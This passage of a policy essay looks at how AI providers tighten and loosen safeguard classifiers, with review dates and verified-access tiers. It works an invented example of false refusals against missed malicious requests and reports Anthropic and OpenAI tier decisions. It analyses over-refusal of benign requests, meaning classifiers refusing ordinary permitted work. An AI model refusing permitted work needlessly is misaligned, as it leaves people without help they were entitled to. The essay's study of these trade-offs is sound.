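A provider that tightens its safeguards under pressure could also announce when it will review the change. When Anthropic added a classifier in July to satisfy the government, for example, it could have promised a review after 60 days. The review could have covered how many harmful requests the classifier had stopped, how many harmless coding requests it had flagged, and whether other models had the same capabilities by then.

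An automatic expiry date would put more pressure on the provider, but it could remove a safeguard that still worked, and attackers could plan for the date. A better rule might be that the safeguard ends unless the provider publishes evidence for keeping it. The government could accept a similar condition when it asks for a safeguard, so that loosening it on schedule wouldn't look like breaking a promise.

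Anthropic largely undid the July change within two months without any such rule. Review dates would therefore matter most for safeguards that affect too few people to cause a public protest, or that make answers worse without users knowing why.

### Does verified access undo a ratchet?

Verified access can undo tighter safeguards for the people who get it, but it may also give a provider a reason to keep them tight for everyone else. The invented provider from earlier shows why. It could refuse 5% of its 990,000 benign requests (setting A), or refuse 15% and catch 700 more malicious requests (setting B). If it thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, it chooses A, because B adds about 141 false refusals for each miss it prevents.

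Suppose that 40% of the benign requests come from verified defenders, whom the classifier no longer blocks, and that no attacker gets verified. Moving from A to B now causes only 59,400 extra false refusals, or about 85 for each miss prevented. The same provider therefore chooses B. It stops 700 more malicious requests, and the verified defenders are better off. But it also refuses 89,100 benign requests, compared with 49,500 under A with nobody verified. All of those refusals go to people without verification, who may include the shopkeeper and the student.

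Exempting verified professionals from the public safeguards could be a good trade-off if failing to block a malicious request would be very harmful and verification is easy. It is a worse one if the people who can't get verified are those whom refusals harm most. The arrangement may also last, because the professionals who would have complained most effectively about the public safeguards no longer have to use them.

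So far, the two companies have taken different approaches. Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its public models in September and again in November, a month after introducing the new tiers, so offering verified access didn't stop it from loosening them for everyone else. OpenAI kept Astra's public safeguards strict and relaxed them only for its most closely vetted customers. Both programmes were already running by the time of the June export order, so neither began as a response to it.

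Verified access is also easier to take away than a looser public setting. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI's Blue members lost their lower refusal rate on Astra though they had done nothing wrong. Some work that was open to the public may also come to require verification, as malware analysis partly did when Anthropic began advising blocked professionals to apply for it.
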